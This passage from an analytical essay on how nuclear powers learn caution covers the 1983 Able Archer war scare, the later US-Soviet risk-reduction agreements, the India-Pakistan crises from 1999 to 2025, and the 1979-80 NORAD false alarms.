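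For now, Miles has the better case on the Soviet leaders and the Board on the Soviet forces. There is little sign that Andropov or the Politburo expected an attack, but parts of the air force behaved as if one were possible. Their behavior could have been dangerous even if the leaders were calm, because Soviet intelligence was looking for signs that American bases were going on alert, and Minter had just asked Perroots whether they should.

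Officials in 1984 could not wait for archives to open, and the Board mainly criticized how they had handled their uncertainty. Analysts had picked the explanation they thought most likely, that the war scare was propaganda, and defended it in the estimate. The Board wanted them to set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it was and consider what would happen if Washington wrongly rejected it. Washington would lose little by taking fake Soviet fear seriously, but if the fear was real and Washington ignored it, a provocative exercise could help start a war. The possibility that the fear was real therefore deserved more attention than its probability alone would suggest.

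### Reagan changes his mind

Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and even in the "evil empire" speech he looked forward to their elimination. In the autumn of 1983 he began to think differently about how Moscow saw him. On 10 October he recorded in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about the nuclear destruction of Lawrence, Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". At about the time of Able Archer he received his first briefing on the nuclear war plans. According to The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983*, he heard that even a winnable nuclear war would kill at least 60 million people.

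A week after the exercise, on 18 November, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended it. He largely did so in a televised speech on 16 January 1984, saying that the two countries shared an interest in avoiding war and reducing their weapons, and calling for a serious dialogue. He imagined a Soviet couple and an American couple sheltering from the rain together and discovering how much they had in common.

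Able Archer probably influenced this speech less than popular accounts suggest. Jones and colleagues found that the president's daily intelligence brief did not mention the exercise while it was under way. Reagan read a full summary of the Soviet preparations only in June 1984, five months after the speech, when he called them "really scary". The film, the briefing and the general hostility of that autumn better explain what he wrote in November.

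Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, denied that Reagan had undergone any conversion. In 1988 he told intelligence officers that Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second, and that the January speech was a step in this plan. Miles quotes him as saying that Reagan thought the Soviets were either "paranoid in strange ways" or faking fear to intimidate him, and that Washington should ignore it either way. The National Security Archive points out that Reagan's diary contradicts this account. The diary is the better source, since Reagan wrote it at the time and McFarlane was speaking five years later. A long-standing plan may well explain why Reagan was willing to negotiate in 1984, but not why he wanted to reassure Moscow that it was safe.

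Reagan was still unsure afterwards. He asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just "huffing and puffing". He also wrote that "maybe they are scared of us" and that he would like to explore this with them face to face, according to the National Security Archive. This is complex learning, though tentative. He had wanted Soviet leaders to respect American strength, and now he also wanted them not to be afraid.

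Gorbachev's arrival as general secretary in March 1985 cannot explain a speech given fourteen months earlier, but it explains what came next much better. The two governments agreed in July 1984 to add fax machines to the hotline, but Reagan did not meet a Soviet leader until November 1985, when he met Gorbachev in Geneva. Reagan's new view made Washington readier for an agreement, but an agreement also required a Soviet leader who wanted one and was well enough to negotiate.

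### Centres, launches and exercises

At Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to study the idea of centres for reducing nuclear risk. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had been promoting the idea since before Able Archer, partly because they feared that a third country or terrorists might set off a war between the superpowers. Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, so one person did carry a lesson from the 1970s into the 1980s.

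The two governments signed the agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in September 1987. The American centre is in the State Department, and Moscow put its own in the Defence Ministry. Their staff exchange routine notices over a dedicated link, while the hotline remains for leaders in a crisis. Because the staff exchange messages on quiet days, they will notice sooner when something is missing or odd.

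In May 1988 the two sides agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date and the areas of launch and impact. The 1971 accidents agreement had required notice of only some launches. The June 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities set out what to do when troops or aircraft strayed across a border, as Maultsby's U-2 had in 1962. It also restricted the dangerous use of lasers and interference with the other side's command networks.

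None of these agreements required NATO to announce an exercise like Able Archer. In September 1989 the superpowers agreed to give each other two weeks' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers, but Able Archer had only simulated bomber flights. As early as March 1984, a senior intelligence official had circulated a memorandum raising the idea of warning Moscow about future nuclear exercises, and Colin Powell, then a military assistant at the Pentagon, had cautioned that a worldwide nuclear exercise could look like an intention to use the weapons. Yet in February 1990 the Board was still recommending that the United States review how it managed its exercises.

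### How the earlier lessons were lost

American beliefs before November 1983 are clear. Analysts knew that the United States would not attack first and assumed that Moscow knew it too. It is also clear what frightened Reagan, and that he changed what he told Moscow. The dispute is over what the Soviets believed. Both governments later changed their procedures, but they probably did not learn the same thing from Able Archer, since most Soviet officials who have spoken about it deny that there was anything to learn. By 1989 the two governments had come to share a more general belief that routine military activity could be misread.

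Changes of leadership explain only part of what went wrong in 1983. Almost none of the Americans who had managed the 1973 crisis were still in senior posts. Reagan's officials distrusted détente and had little reason to preserve its habits, such as regular private talks about what each side feared. But Moscow still had experienced officials. Andropov and Gromyko had both sat through the Politburo debate of 1973, and Dobrynin was still the ambassador in Washington, yet these men suspected that Reagan had arranged the loss of an airliner.

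The agreements that had survived were also little help. The hotline and the 1973 promise of urgent consultations were meant for leaders who knew they were in a crisis, and in November 1983 Washington did not know there was anything to consult about.

The later agreements have lasted better than the memory of the events that made them seem necessary. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. But the Board's study stayed secret until 2015, and in 2025 the State Department deleted 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's memorandum, from its official history of American foreign policy. The National Security Archive, which had kept copies, republished them that November.

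## India and Pakistan, and the statistical record: do newer nuclear powers learn too?

India and Pakistan each tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and their first crisis as declared nuclear powers came a year later. Before it, their leaders could read about Berlin, Cuba and the hotline. If governments can learn nuclear caution from other countries' experience, these two had a good chance to do so.

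India and Pakistan also had a harder rivalry to manage than Washington and Moscow did. They had fought three wars by 1971, and they still dispute Kashmir, where a military boundary called the Line of Control separates their forces. Militant groups based in Pakistan attack targets in India. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, points out that Washington and Moscow were far apart and had no direct territorial dispute or chronic terrorism. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, likewise conclude from five crises that Cold War logic does not apply. Sood and Yusuf's agreement is more credible because they served rival governments, Sood as an Indian diplomat and Yusuf as Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022.

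### Lahore and Kargil, 1999

The two governments copied the superpowers' agreements quickly. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, and his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore and promised steps to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents and misunderstandings. Washington and Moscow had taken more than twenty years from the first Soviet bomb to reach their own agreement on nuclear accidents. India and Pakistan also exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every 1 January, under an older agreement not to attack them.

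But the Pakistani army had begun preparing an operation in Kashmir before that winter. In the spring its soldiers crossed the Line of Control near Kargil and occupied heights above the road that supplies Ladakh, an Indian region on the Chinese border. Sood writes that Pakistan's political leaders had not received a full briefing. Whatever Sharif had learned about nuclear danger, his generals were acting on a different view.

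Pakistan said the men on the heights were Kashmiri militants. Indian intelligence then intercepted a telephone call between Pervez Musharraf, the Pakistani army chief, who was visiting Beijing, and his chief of staff in Islamabad. The call showed that the army had planned the operation. India attacked uphill and used its air force, but ordered its pilots not to cross the Line of Control. In July President Clinton refused to help Sharif and told him to withdraw. The fighting ended on 26 July.

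On 30 May Pakistan's foreign secretary said that his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal". Two days later a spokesman said the secretary had not meant nuclear weapons. An American official later wrote that US intelligence had seen signs of Pakistani nuclear preparations, but Musharraf denied having moved any weapons.

Many scholars treat Kargil as proof that the bomb emboldened Pakistan, but War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes this. Musharraf compared the operation to India's occupation of the Siachen glacier in 1984, a grievance older than the 1998 tests. Gerchicoff's *Restraining Kargil* (2013) credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the fighting limited. Nuclear weapons could have both encouraged Pakistan to start a small war and discouraged India from widening it. Political scientists call this combination the stability-instability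 paradox. Bailo and Goldsmith's *No paradox here?* defines it as the proposition that nuclear weapons deter nuclear war but increase conventional conflict between the states that have them.

Pakistan has not tried to seize territory this way again, and Sood concludes that it learned the lesson. But he also says that the terrain, better surveillance and current force levels now make such a seizure impractical. Pakistan's army might therefore have stopped even if it had learned nothing about nuclear danger.

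### A million soldiers, 2001 to 2002

On 13 December 2001 gunmen from Pakistan-based groups attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised its army and demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty suspects. Pakistan mobilised too, and soon nearly a million soldiers faced each other. Even so, the two governments exchanged their lists of nuclear facilities on 1 January as usual and warned each other before missile tests.

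Musharraf, by then president, banned five militant groups in January, and the danger seemed to pass. General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw Pakistan's nuclear weapons, told two Italian physicists that Pakistan would use them only if its existence as a state was at stake. On 14 May, gunmen killed 34 soldiers and family members at an Indian army camp. Pakistan tested several nuclear-capable missiles over the following two weeks, and Western governments told their citizens to leave. In June the American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, got Musharraf to promise to permanently stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir.

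Brajesh Mishra, Vajpayee's national security adviser, later said that India had been fairly certain Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian troops crossed the border. He thought actual use was "uncertain, perhaps doubtful", but the risk of all-out war was enough to worry him.

Both sides drew practical lessons. India's reserve formations had needed more than a month to reach the border, and Sood estimates that the mobilisation cost about $1.5 billion and caused 798 casualties, although no war took place. Indian strategists began discussing a plan called Cold Start, in which brigades would make quick, shallow attacks before Pakistan could prepare. Indian officials denied adopting it, but Pakistan used the discussion to justify a missile with a 70-kilometre range for battlefield nuclear weapons. Khan and Jacobs used this kind of weapon to show how simple and complex learning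 can conflict. India's search for a faster way to attack and Pakistan's search for a way to stop such an attack together made early nuclear use more likely.

### From restraint to air strikes

A ceasefire along the Line of Control began in November 2003 and lasted five years. During that time, India and Pakistan held secret talks on Kashmir, agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, and signed an agreement on nuclear accidents.

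In November 2008 ten members of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based militant group, attacked Mumbai and killed more than 170 people. India did not retaliate with force. Some of the officials Sood spoke to in Delhi at the time thought Pakistan's readiness to use nuclear weapons first had deterred India. Others thought India could not hit the group's leaders without killing civilians, so it preferred to have Washington pressure Pakistan.

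India's later actions suggest that the restraint it showed in 2008 was not a lasting lesson. In September 2016, militants killed 19 soldiers at an army camp in Uri, in Kashmir. Narendra Modi, who had become prime minister two years earlier after promising a tougher foreign policy, sent five teams across the Line of Control for one night. India then told Pakistan's director of military operations that the raid was over. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened, so its government did not have to retaliate.

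In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, also in Kashmir. Twelve Indian jets bombed what India called a militant training camp at Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. Pakistan sent aircraft into Indian Kashmir the next day and captured an Indian pilot in the fight that followed. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, recalled that Indian officials believed Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack. Pakistan's army chief told another American official that India had moved its nuclear weapons first. Pompeo wrote that it took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration but accepts that American diplomacy was critical. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March.

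The two governments drew very different conclusions. Modi claimed to have called Pakistan's nuclear bluff, while Kidwai said that Pakistan's response had restored stability and that "no new normal was allowed to prevail".

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, a tourist town in Indian Kashmir. India suspended its treaty with Pakistan on sharing the waters of the Indus, and on 7 May attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani Kashmir, including the headquarters of two militant groups in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. The attack lasted 25 minutes. India told the Pakistani military that it had avoided military targets and would stop there unless Pakistan escalated.

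This was also the approach in 2016, but this time Pakistan could not deny explosions in Punjab. It reported 31 civilian deaths and claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft. Each side could then have claimed success and stopped, but they attacked each other with drones and missiles for three nights. On 10 May India struck nine Pakistani airfields, and Pakistan claimed to have hit 26 Indian targets. A ceasefire began that afternoon.

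BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) rates the crisis as the two countries' most severe military confrontation since 1971. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, rate it as the most severe only since Kargil. The ranking depends on the measure used, since the Kargil fighting lasted much longer but stayed in the mountains. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) finds that the 2025 fighting went beyond earlier limits in its geographic reach, weapons and effects. It also warns that false information spread on an unprecedented scale and still makes it hard to know what happened.

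There was less talk of nuclear weapons than in earlier crises. Sood finds almost no nuclear signalling apart from reports that Pakistan was calling a meeting of the body that controls its arsenal. The defence minister said no such meeting had taken place. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, Pakistan chose not to fire its Babur cruise missile because the missile can also carry a nuclear warhead and India might have mistaken its use for nuclear escalation.

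Vice President JD Vance said on 8 May that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". Within a day he phoned Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and India insisted that Washington had played no part in it.

### Better at limited war

Sood argues that Indian and Pakistani leaders have contained escalation "rather adeptly", and good evidence supports this. They have warned each other of missile tests, telephoned after strikes and avoided weapons that the other side might misread. The two governments have become better at this kind of crisis management. BASIC attributes their success in stepping back from past crises to a shared fear of nuclear war and to each side's confidence that the other will not force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation.

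India has also learned that it can strike harder each time. In 1999 its pilots stayed on their own side of the Line of Control. Its soldiers crossed the line in 2016, its aircraft bombed Pakistan proper in 2019, and its missiles hit Pakistani air bases in 2025. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* describes a growing willingness to fight below the nuclear threshold and reports that both governments believe their crises will not become nuclear. Washington worried when Moscow showed similar confidence over Berlin.

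Most of this is simple learning. India still wants to punish attacks without starting a nuclear war, and has found better ways to do so. Pakistan still wants its nuclear weapons to limit Indian retaliation. Neither knows exactly where the other's threshold for nuclear use is, and Pakistan keeps its own vague on purpose, so India could find out where it is only by crossing it.

Success has also made restraint politically harder. After the ceasefire, Modi said India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail" and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Sood reads this as a warning that India's next strikes may go beyond militant targets. The two sides disagree about who won. India says its attacks on the air bases made Pakistan ask for a ceasefire, while Pakistan points to the Indian aircraft it says it shot down. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz,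 2026) compares these accounts because each may shape how its side acts in the next crisis. If both governments believe they won, neither has much reason to be more careful.

India and Pakistan have also come to rely on Washington to help end their crises. Sood thinks they still need an outside power to help them stop without losing face. The United States and the Soviet Union had no stronger third country to turn to, and the United States and China do not have one either.

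### Cohen's theory of fear

Musharraf's conduct in 2002 is central to Cohen's theory of how leaders learn nuclear caution. Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, argues that new nuclear powers are dangerous at first and then moderate. Cohen's two articles together set out the following steps:

1. Leaders judge what nuclear weapons can do by the examples that come most easily to mind, a bias known as the availability heuristic. They readily recall threats that worked, so coercion looks safe.
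2. They use threats or seize territory to change something they dislike, and this causes a nuclear crisis.
3. They come to believe that nuclear war may begin within hours or days, and they are afraid. Cohen thinks that no amount of reading about nuclear war has the same effect.
4. If they believe they have some control over the outcome, fear makes them less willing to take risks. It has little effect on people who think they have no control, or complete control.
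5. They avoid policies like the ones that caused the crisis. Their successors have often lived through the same fear and behave in the same way.

Cohen concludes from the fourth step that Washington should not threaten to overthrow the government of a new nuclear power, because a leader who expects to be overthrown no matter what he does has no reason to be cautious.

The psychological evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people who had seen frightening images, such as pictures of snakes or the September 11 attacks, then made less risky choices. Cohen says the effect is much larger in world leaders facing nuclear war. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test world leaders, so they cannot show it.

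Khrushchev is the strongest case. Cohen finds plenty of evidence that he feared imminent nuclear war over Cuba, but none that he did over Berlin. "Of course I was scared," Khrushchev said in December 1962, adding that it would have been insane not to be. He was more cautious after Cuba, which fits the theory, although fear was probably not the only reason.

Mao's fear is also well documented. In March 1969, less than five years after China's first nuclear test, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. Mao came to expect a Soviet nuclear attack. That autumn China's leaders left Beijing and the army went on full alert. When a plane carrying Soviet negotiators was due in October, Mao's deputy, Lin Biao, demanded reports every few minutes. China has not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since.

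However, Mao fits the fourth step poorly. He emptied his capital because he thought a surprise attack might come at any moment, which suggests he didn't feel much in control. Cohen's inference that he felt some control rests largely on his power inside China, which gave him no control over Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union's much stronger forces could also explain why China stopped.

Cohen's main evidence about Musharraf is Musharraf's own statement that he "hardly slept" at the end of May 2002 and feared imminent nuclear war. He told Cohen this in an interview in Seattle in March 2010, almost eight years later, when he had good reason to present himself as having learned from danger. Cohen also notes that Musharraf publicly warned against miscalculation on 1 June 2002, and that Pakistani newspapers had covered the crisis that week about eight times as heavily as the attack on the Indian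 parliament. This shows that Pakistanis were alarmed, but it is weaker evidence of what Musharraf felt.

Pakistan's behaviour did change. Deaths in the Kashmir insurgency rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, then fell nearly to their pre-1990 level by 2012. But Washington was also pressing Musharraf to act against militants after September 11, and Cohen admits that the effect of this pressure is hard to separate from that of Musharraf's fear. Cohen argues that Pakistan never really gave in, since it handed no militants to India and released many of those it arrested. If so, Musharraf's turn towards caution was also less complete than the theory requires.

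The Mumbai attack came three months after Musharraf resigned as president. Sood says intercepted conversations and a captured gunman provided credible evidence that Pakistan's military intelligence service was involved. Either Musharraf's successors did not share his fear, or the people who handled the militants did not.

India's conduct since 2015 is also difficult for the theory to explain. If Pompeo's account is right, senior Indian officials thought in 2019 that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack, and the theory would predict that India then became more cautious. But in 2025 Modi, who had also been prime minister in 2019, ordered much larger strikes. Perhaps he was never afraid, but without better evidence of what he felt, that is a weak defense of the theory.

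Cohen acknowledges that fear is difficult to measure, and partly addresses this by assuming that leaders who ordered mobilisations that brought war close must have known how close it was. That assumption is risky because Khrushchev sent tanks to Checkpoint Charlie during the Berlin crisis yet, by Cohen's own account, was not afraid of nuclear war at the time. *When Proliferation Causes Peace* still covers only the Soviet Union and Pakistan in depth, with shorter treatments of the United States, China and India.

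### What the numbers add

Statistical studies compare many more countries, and some of their results support the idea that time makes nuclear powers safer. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, used statistical models and illustrative cases to study militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Horowitz found that acquiring nuclear weapons made a state significantly more likely to respond in kind when challenged, and made its opponents significantly more likely to respond in kind when it challenged them. The effect reversed as the state kept its weapons for longer.

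We would expect this pattern if leaders became more careful with experience, but it would also appear if rivals came to know each other's limits, or if the worst disputes were settled for other reasons. The states that had owned nuclear weapons for a long time by 2009 were mostly the same few Cold War powers, so the effect of long experience is hard to separate from that of their shared history. India and Pakistan have recently moved in the opposite direction. Pakistan did not respond in kind in 2016, did so in 2019 and responded much more heavily in 2025. One pair of countries cannot overturn an average, but it does show that rivals don't always become more moderate with experience.

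Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that pairs of states that both have nuclear weapons are not significantly less likely to fight wars, and are neither more nor less belligerent at lower levels of violence. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. An estimate that large is suspect, because statistical models can produce absurd numbers when an event almost never happens in one of the groups they compare.

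Bell and Miller also found more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one of two states has the bomb. They think this is because nuclear powers expand their interests, not because the weapons shield them while they attack stronger neighbours. Their main finding does not prove that nuclear weapons make no difference to war, because a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance when there are few cases. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that opponents of nuclear states used violence with more restraint, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

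Nuclear-armed states may also have shifted to indirect conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict to the existing data and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in it. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent* lists the main forms as proxy wars, help to other countries' forces, covert action and cyber operations. Pakistan's support for militants fits this description. Counting only battles between national armies could therefore make a change of method look like greater caution. But some rivals may have both built bombs and sponsored proxies because they were already hostile, so the correlation alone cannot show that the weapons caused the indirect conflict.

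### How far so few cases can take us

Nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs, but most have no serious quarrel. Britain and France, for example, add nothing to our knowledge of how nuclear enemies behave. Researchers enlarge the sample by counting each pair once per year, but India and Pakistan in 2004 are largely the same case as in 2003. Bailo and Goldsmith criticise the common practice of pooling all pairs of states, which would include pairs such as Bolivia and Nepal that have nothing to fight over.

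Definitions also matter, because there are so few events that reclassifying one can change a study's result. Databases usually require about a thousand battle deaths to count a conflict as a war, and Kargil is close to that line. According to War on the Rocks, Kargil and the 1969 border fighting between China and the Soviet Union were the only two cases before 2019 in which the forces of two nuclear powers had fought each other.

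The number of wars between India and Pakistan provides little evidence of whether their 1998 nuclear tests changed anything. They fought three wars in the 51 years before the tests, or one every 17 years. If the tests had changed nothing and wars had kept coming at random at the same rate, there would still be roughly a one-in-five chance of no war in the 28 years since, and about an even chance of no more than one. Even if Kargil does not count as a war, India and Pakistan would have to avoid war until about 2049 before the chance of such a long peace under these assumptions fell to one in twenty.

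## Learning, luck or deterrence: what explains the absence of nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Leaders learned some caution from their crises, but that may not be why they avoided nuclear war. The weapons may have frightened every leader from the start, leaving little to learn, or the leaders may have been lucky.

### The case that the weapons were enough

Waltz argued that nuclear weapons remove the usual reason for starting a war, the belief that one can win it. With conventional weapons, he wrote in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, countries worry about winning or losing, but with nuclear weapons they "worry about surviving or being annihilated". A leader needs no special training to see this. He also doesn't have to be sure that the enemy would retaliate, because even a small chance of losing several cities outweighs almost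 anything he could gain. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) called the weapons "a tremendous force for peace".

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, made the fullest version of this argument in a 1989 book on what he called the nuclear revolution. He argued that when each side is vulnerable to the other's weapons, neither can win a full-scale war, so a larger arsenal is pointless. Both sides also have strong reasons to be careful in a crisis, because events are hard to predict and a mistake could be fatal.

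The Cold War crises fit this well. Leaders as different as Kennedy, Khrushchev and Brezhnev all stepped back, in their first nuclear crisis as well as in later ones. Schelling's players had never managed a nuclear crisis either, yet nothing the organisers invented could get them to start a war. Francis Gavin, in his chapter of Brooks, Gavin and Arbatov's *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, credits deterrence theory with getting its main prediction right, since great powers have largely stopped fighting wars of conquest. Trade, changing norms and the cost of conventional war might also explain this, but Gavin finds it hard to imagine that deterrence did not play the central part, and he is probably right about deliberate war.

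The theory is worse at explaining how governments behaved short of war. Washington kept buying weapons that could destroy Soviet forces, though the theory implies that superiority was pointless and a force that could retaliate was enough. It also worked hard to keep even friendly countries from getting the bomb. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) reviews four recent books that offer political and strategic reasons for such behaviour. Gavin adds that neither Berlin nor Cuba threatened America's existence, and that these crises might not have happened without nuclear weapons.

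Waltz cites China's conduct abroad during the Cultural Revolution as an example of caution, but Chinese troops ambushed Soviet troops on Zhenbao in that period. Waltz could reply that the fighting stayed small, but if a limited attack on a nuclear superpower counts as caution, it is hard to say what would count against his theory. Khrushchev is also a problem for the theory, because in 1953 he understood what nuclear weapons could do, and he still took his greatest risk nine years later.

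A more basic limit of deterrence is that it offers little protection against someone who believes the other side has already started a war, because it works on people who are deciding whether to start one.

### Missiles that did not exist

In 1979 and 1980 American computers repeatedly gave false warnings of Soviet attacks. Satellites and radars sent their data to the North American air defence command, NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to three other command posts, at Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, at the Pentagon and at a reserve site in Maryland. When something looked odd, the duty officers held a conference call. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 1,544 routine calls in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America.

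If the threat looked possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step was a call that included the president, which had never happened. Between October 1979 and June 1980 there were four threat assessment conferences.

The October alarm came from a radar in Oregon, which mistook a falling rocket body for a missile fired from a submarine. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, joined the call at four in the morning and described it as "a very chilling experience" in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The duty officer decided against raising the alarm further because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

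On 9 November the screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an "attack was underway". That is hard to reconcile with what its officers told Senator Gary Hart a month later, that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start.

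Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) shows that this was misleading. NORAD had been using its working computers to test software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation got into the live displays in a way nobody could later reproduce. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not been given the money.

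Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Three weeks later, a fairly junior State Department official delivered a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Moscow had good reason to worry. He wrote privately that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

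### A chip worth 46 cents

The June 1980 alarms had a different cause, a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD checked its lines to the other posts by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own screens looked normal.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified records:

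1. At 2:25 a.m. SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and eighteen seconds later 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing.
2. At 2:27 SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
3. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines. Shortly afterwards a screen, probably the same one, showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.
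4. At 2:49 the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, although NORAD had told the others nine minutes earlier that the data were false.
5. The conference set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The duty officer ended the conference at 2:57.

Hart and Goldwater describe the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That is generous, given that the conference put another command aircraft in the air. The officers had good reason for doubt within minutes, since the sensors detected nothing and the posts were getting different numbers. But their checklists covered how to respond to an attack and had no instructions for handling a display that none of them believed.

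NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines.

Historians disagree about which of these false alarms one famous story describes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told his colleague Robert Gates that Odom had woken him at three in the morning to report first 250 and then 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account puts the call in November 1979, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, puts it on 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour and the number of missiles better, but it fits less well with the finding that every command post doubted the data within minutes.

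### Do organisations learn from accidents?

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June, because people had corrected the machines at every step. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, states that the false alarms "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The evidence about what happened better supports the senators, since the crews could switch their engines off again and there is no sign that anyone proposed firing a missile.

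Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, objects that the same error could have ended differently on another night. If relations had been worse that week, or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time, officers might have launched the bombers. Such a coincidence was plausible, since a Soviet training launch had caused a separate threat assessment conference on 15 March 1980. American war plans had also just gained an option to fire missiles while an attack was still under way. Odom had argued in a 1979 memorandum, since published by the National Security Archive, that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for that option.

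Sagan's larger complaint is about how organisations explain their accidents. Officials blamed first a tape and then a chip, which let them treat each alarm as an isolated fault in a sound design. After the November alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software, but the next failure, in June, came from the communications equipment. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, warned Carter to expect another, unrelated malfunction but assured him there was "no chance" of an irretrievable step. Brown also reported that the suspect chip had not failed again when tested, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

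This is a strong criticism, but the repairs went beyond the chip. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

### How luck drops out of the story

Luck here means that something other than the control of leaders and their organisations prevented a disaster. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) argues that political and military leaders have long acknowledged nuclear luck, while scholars have left it out of their accounts. His earlier article, *The unbearable lightness of luck*, traces overconfidence about controlling nuclear crises to failures to learn from them.

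Weiner (2023) describes how the usual stories about near misses leave out luck. They suggest that deterrence fails "safe" because cooler heads prevail and the safeguards work, so each near miss becomes another reason to trust the system. Hart and Goldwater, for example, wrote in their report that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980. A Pentagon study, written without knowledge of the missile trade or the submarines' torpedoes, similarly called the Cuban missile crisis "a controlled conflict".

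But not every good outcome was luck. The officer who waited for a second radar in October 1979 was using a check that engineers had built into the system for that purpose. It was luck, however, that no false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis fooled everyone who saw it.

### What survival proves

*Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan unfair to Waltz, because his view has to hold in every crisis while a single disaster would prove Sagan right. But until then, each year without a nuclear war seems to support Waltz, even if the risk is high.

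Knopf (2025), in *The Inherent Unpredictability of Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of nuclear use. In a January 2026 talk, Knopf gave two reasons, each of which makes the other worse: the evidence about deterrence is uncertain, and every strategy involves trade-offs. For example, starting the engines of SAC's bombers at the first warning made the bombers more likely to survive a real attack but also made a false alarm more dangerous, and nobody knew the probability of either event well enough to say which effect mattered more. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) is more optimistic that forecasts can help governments manage escalation.

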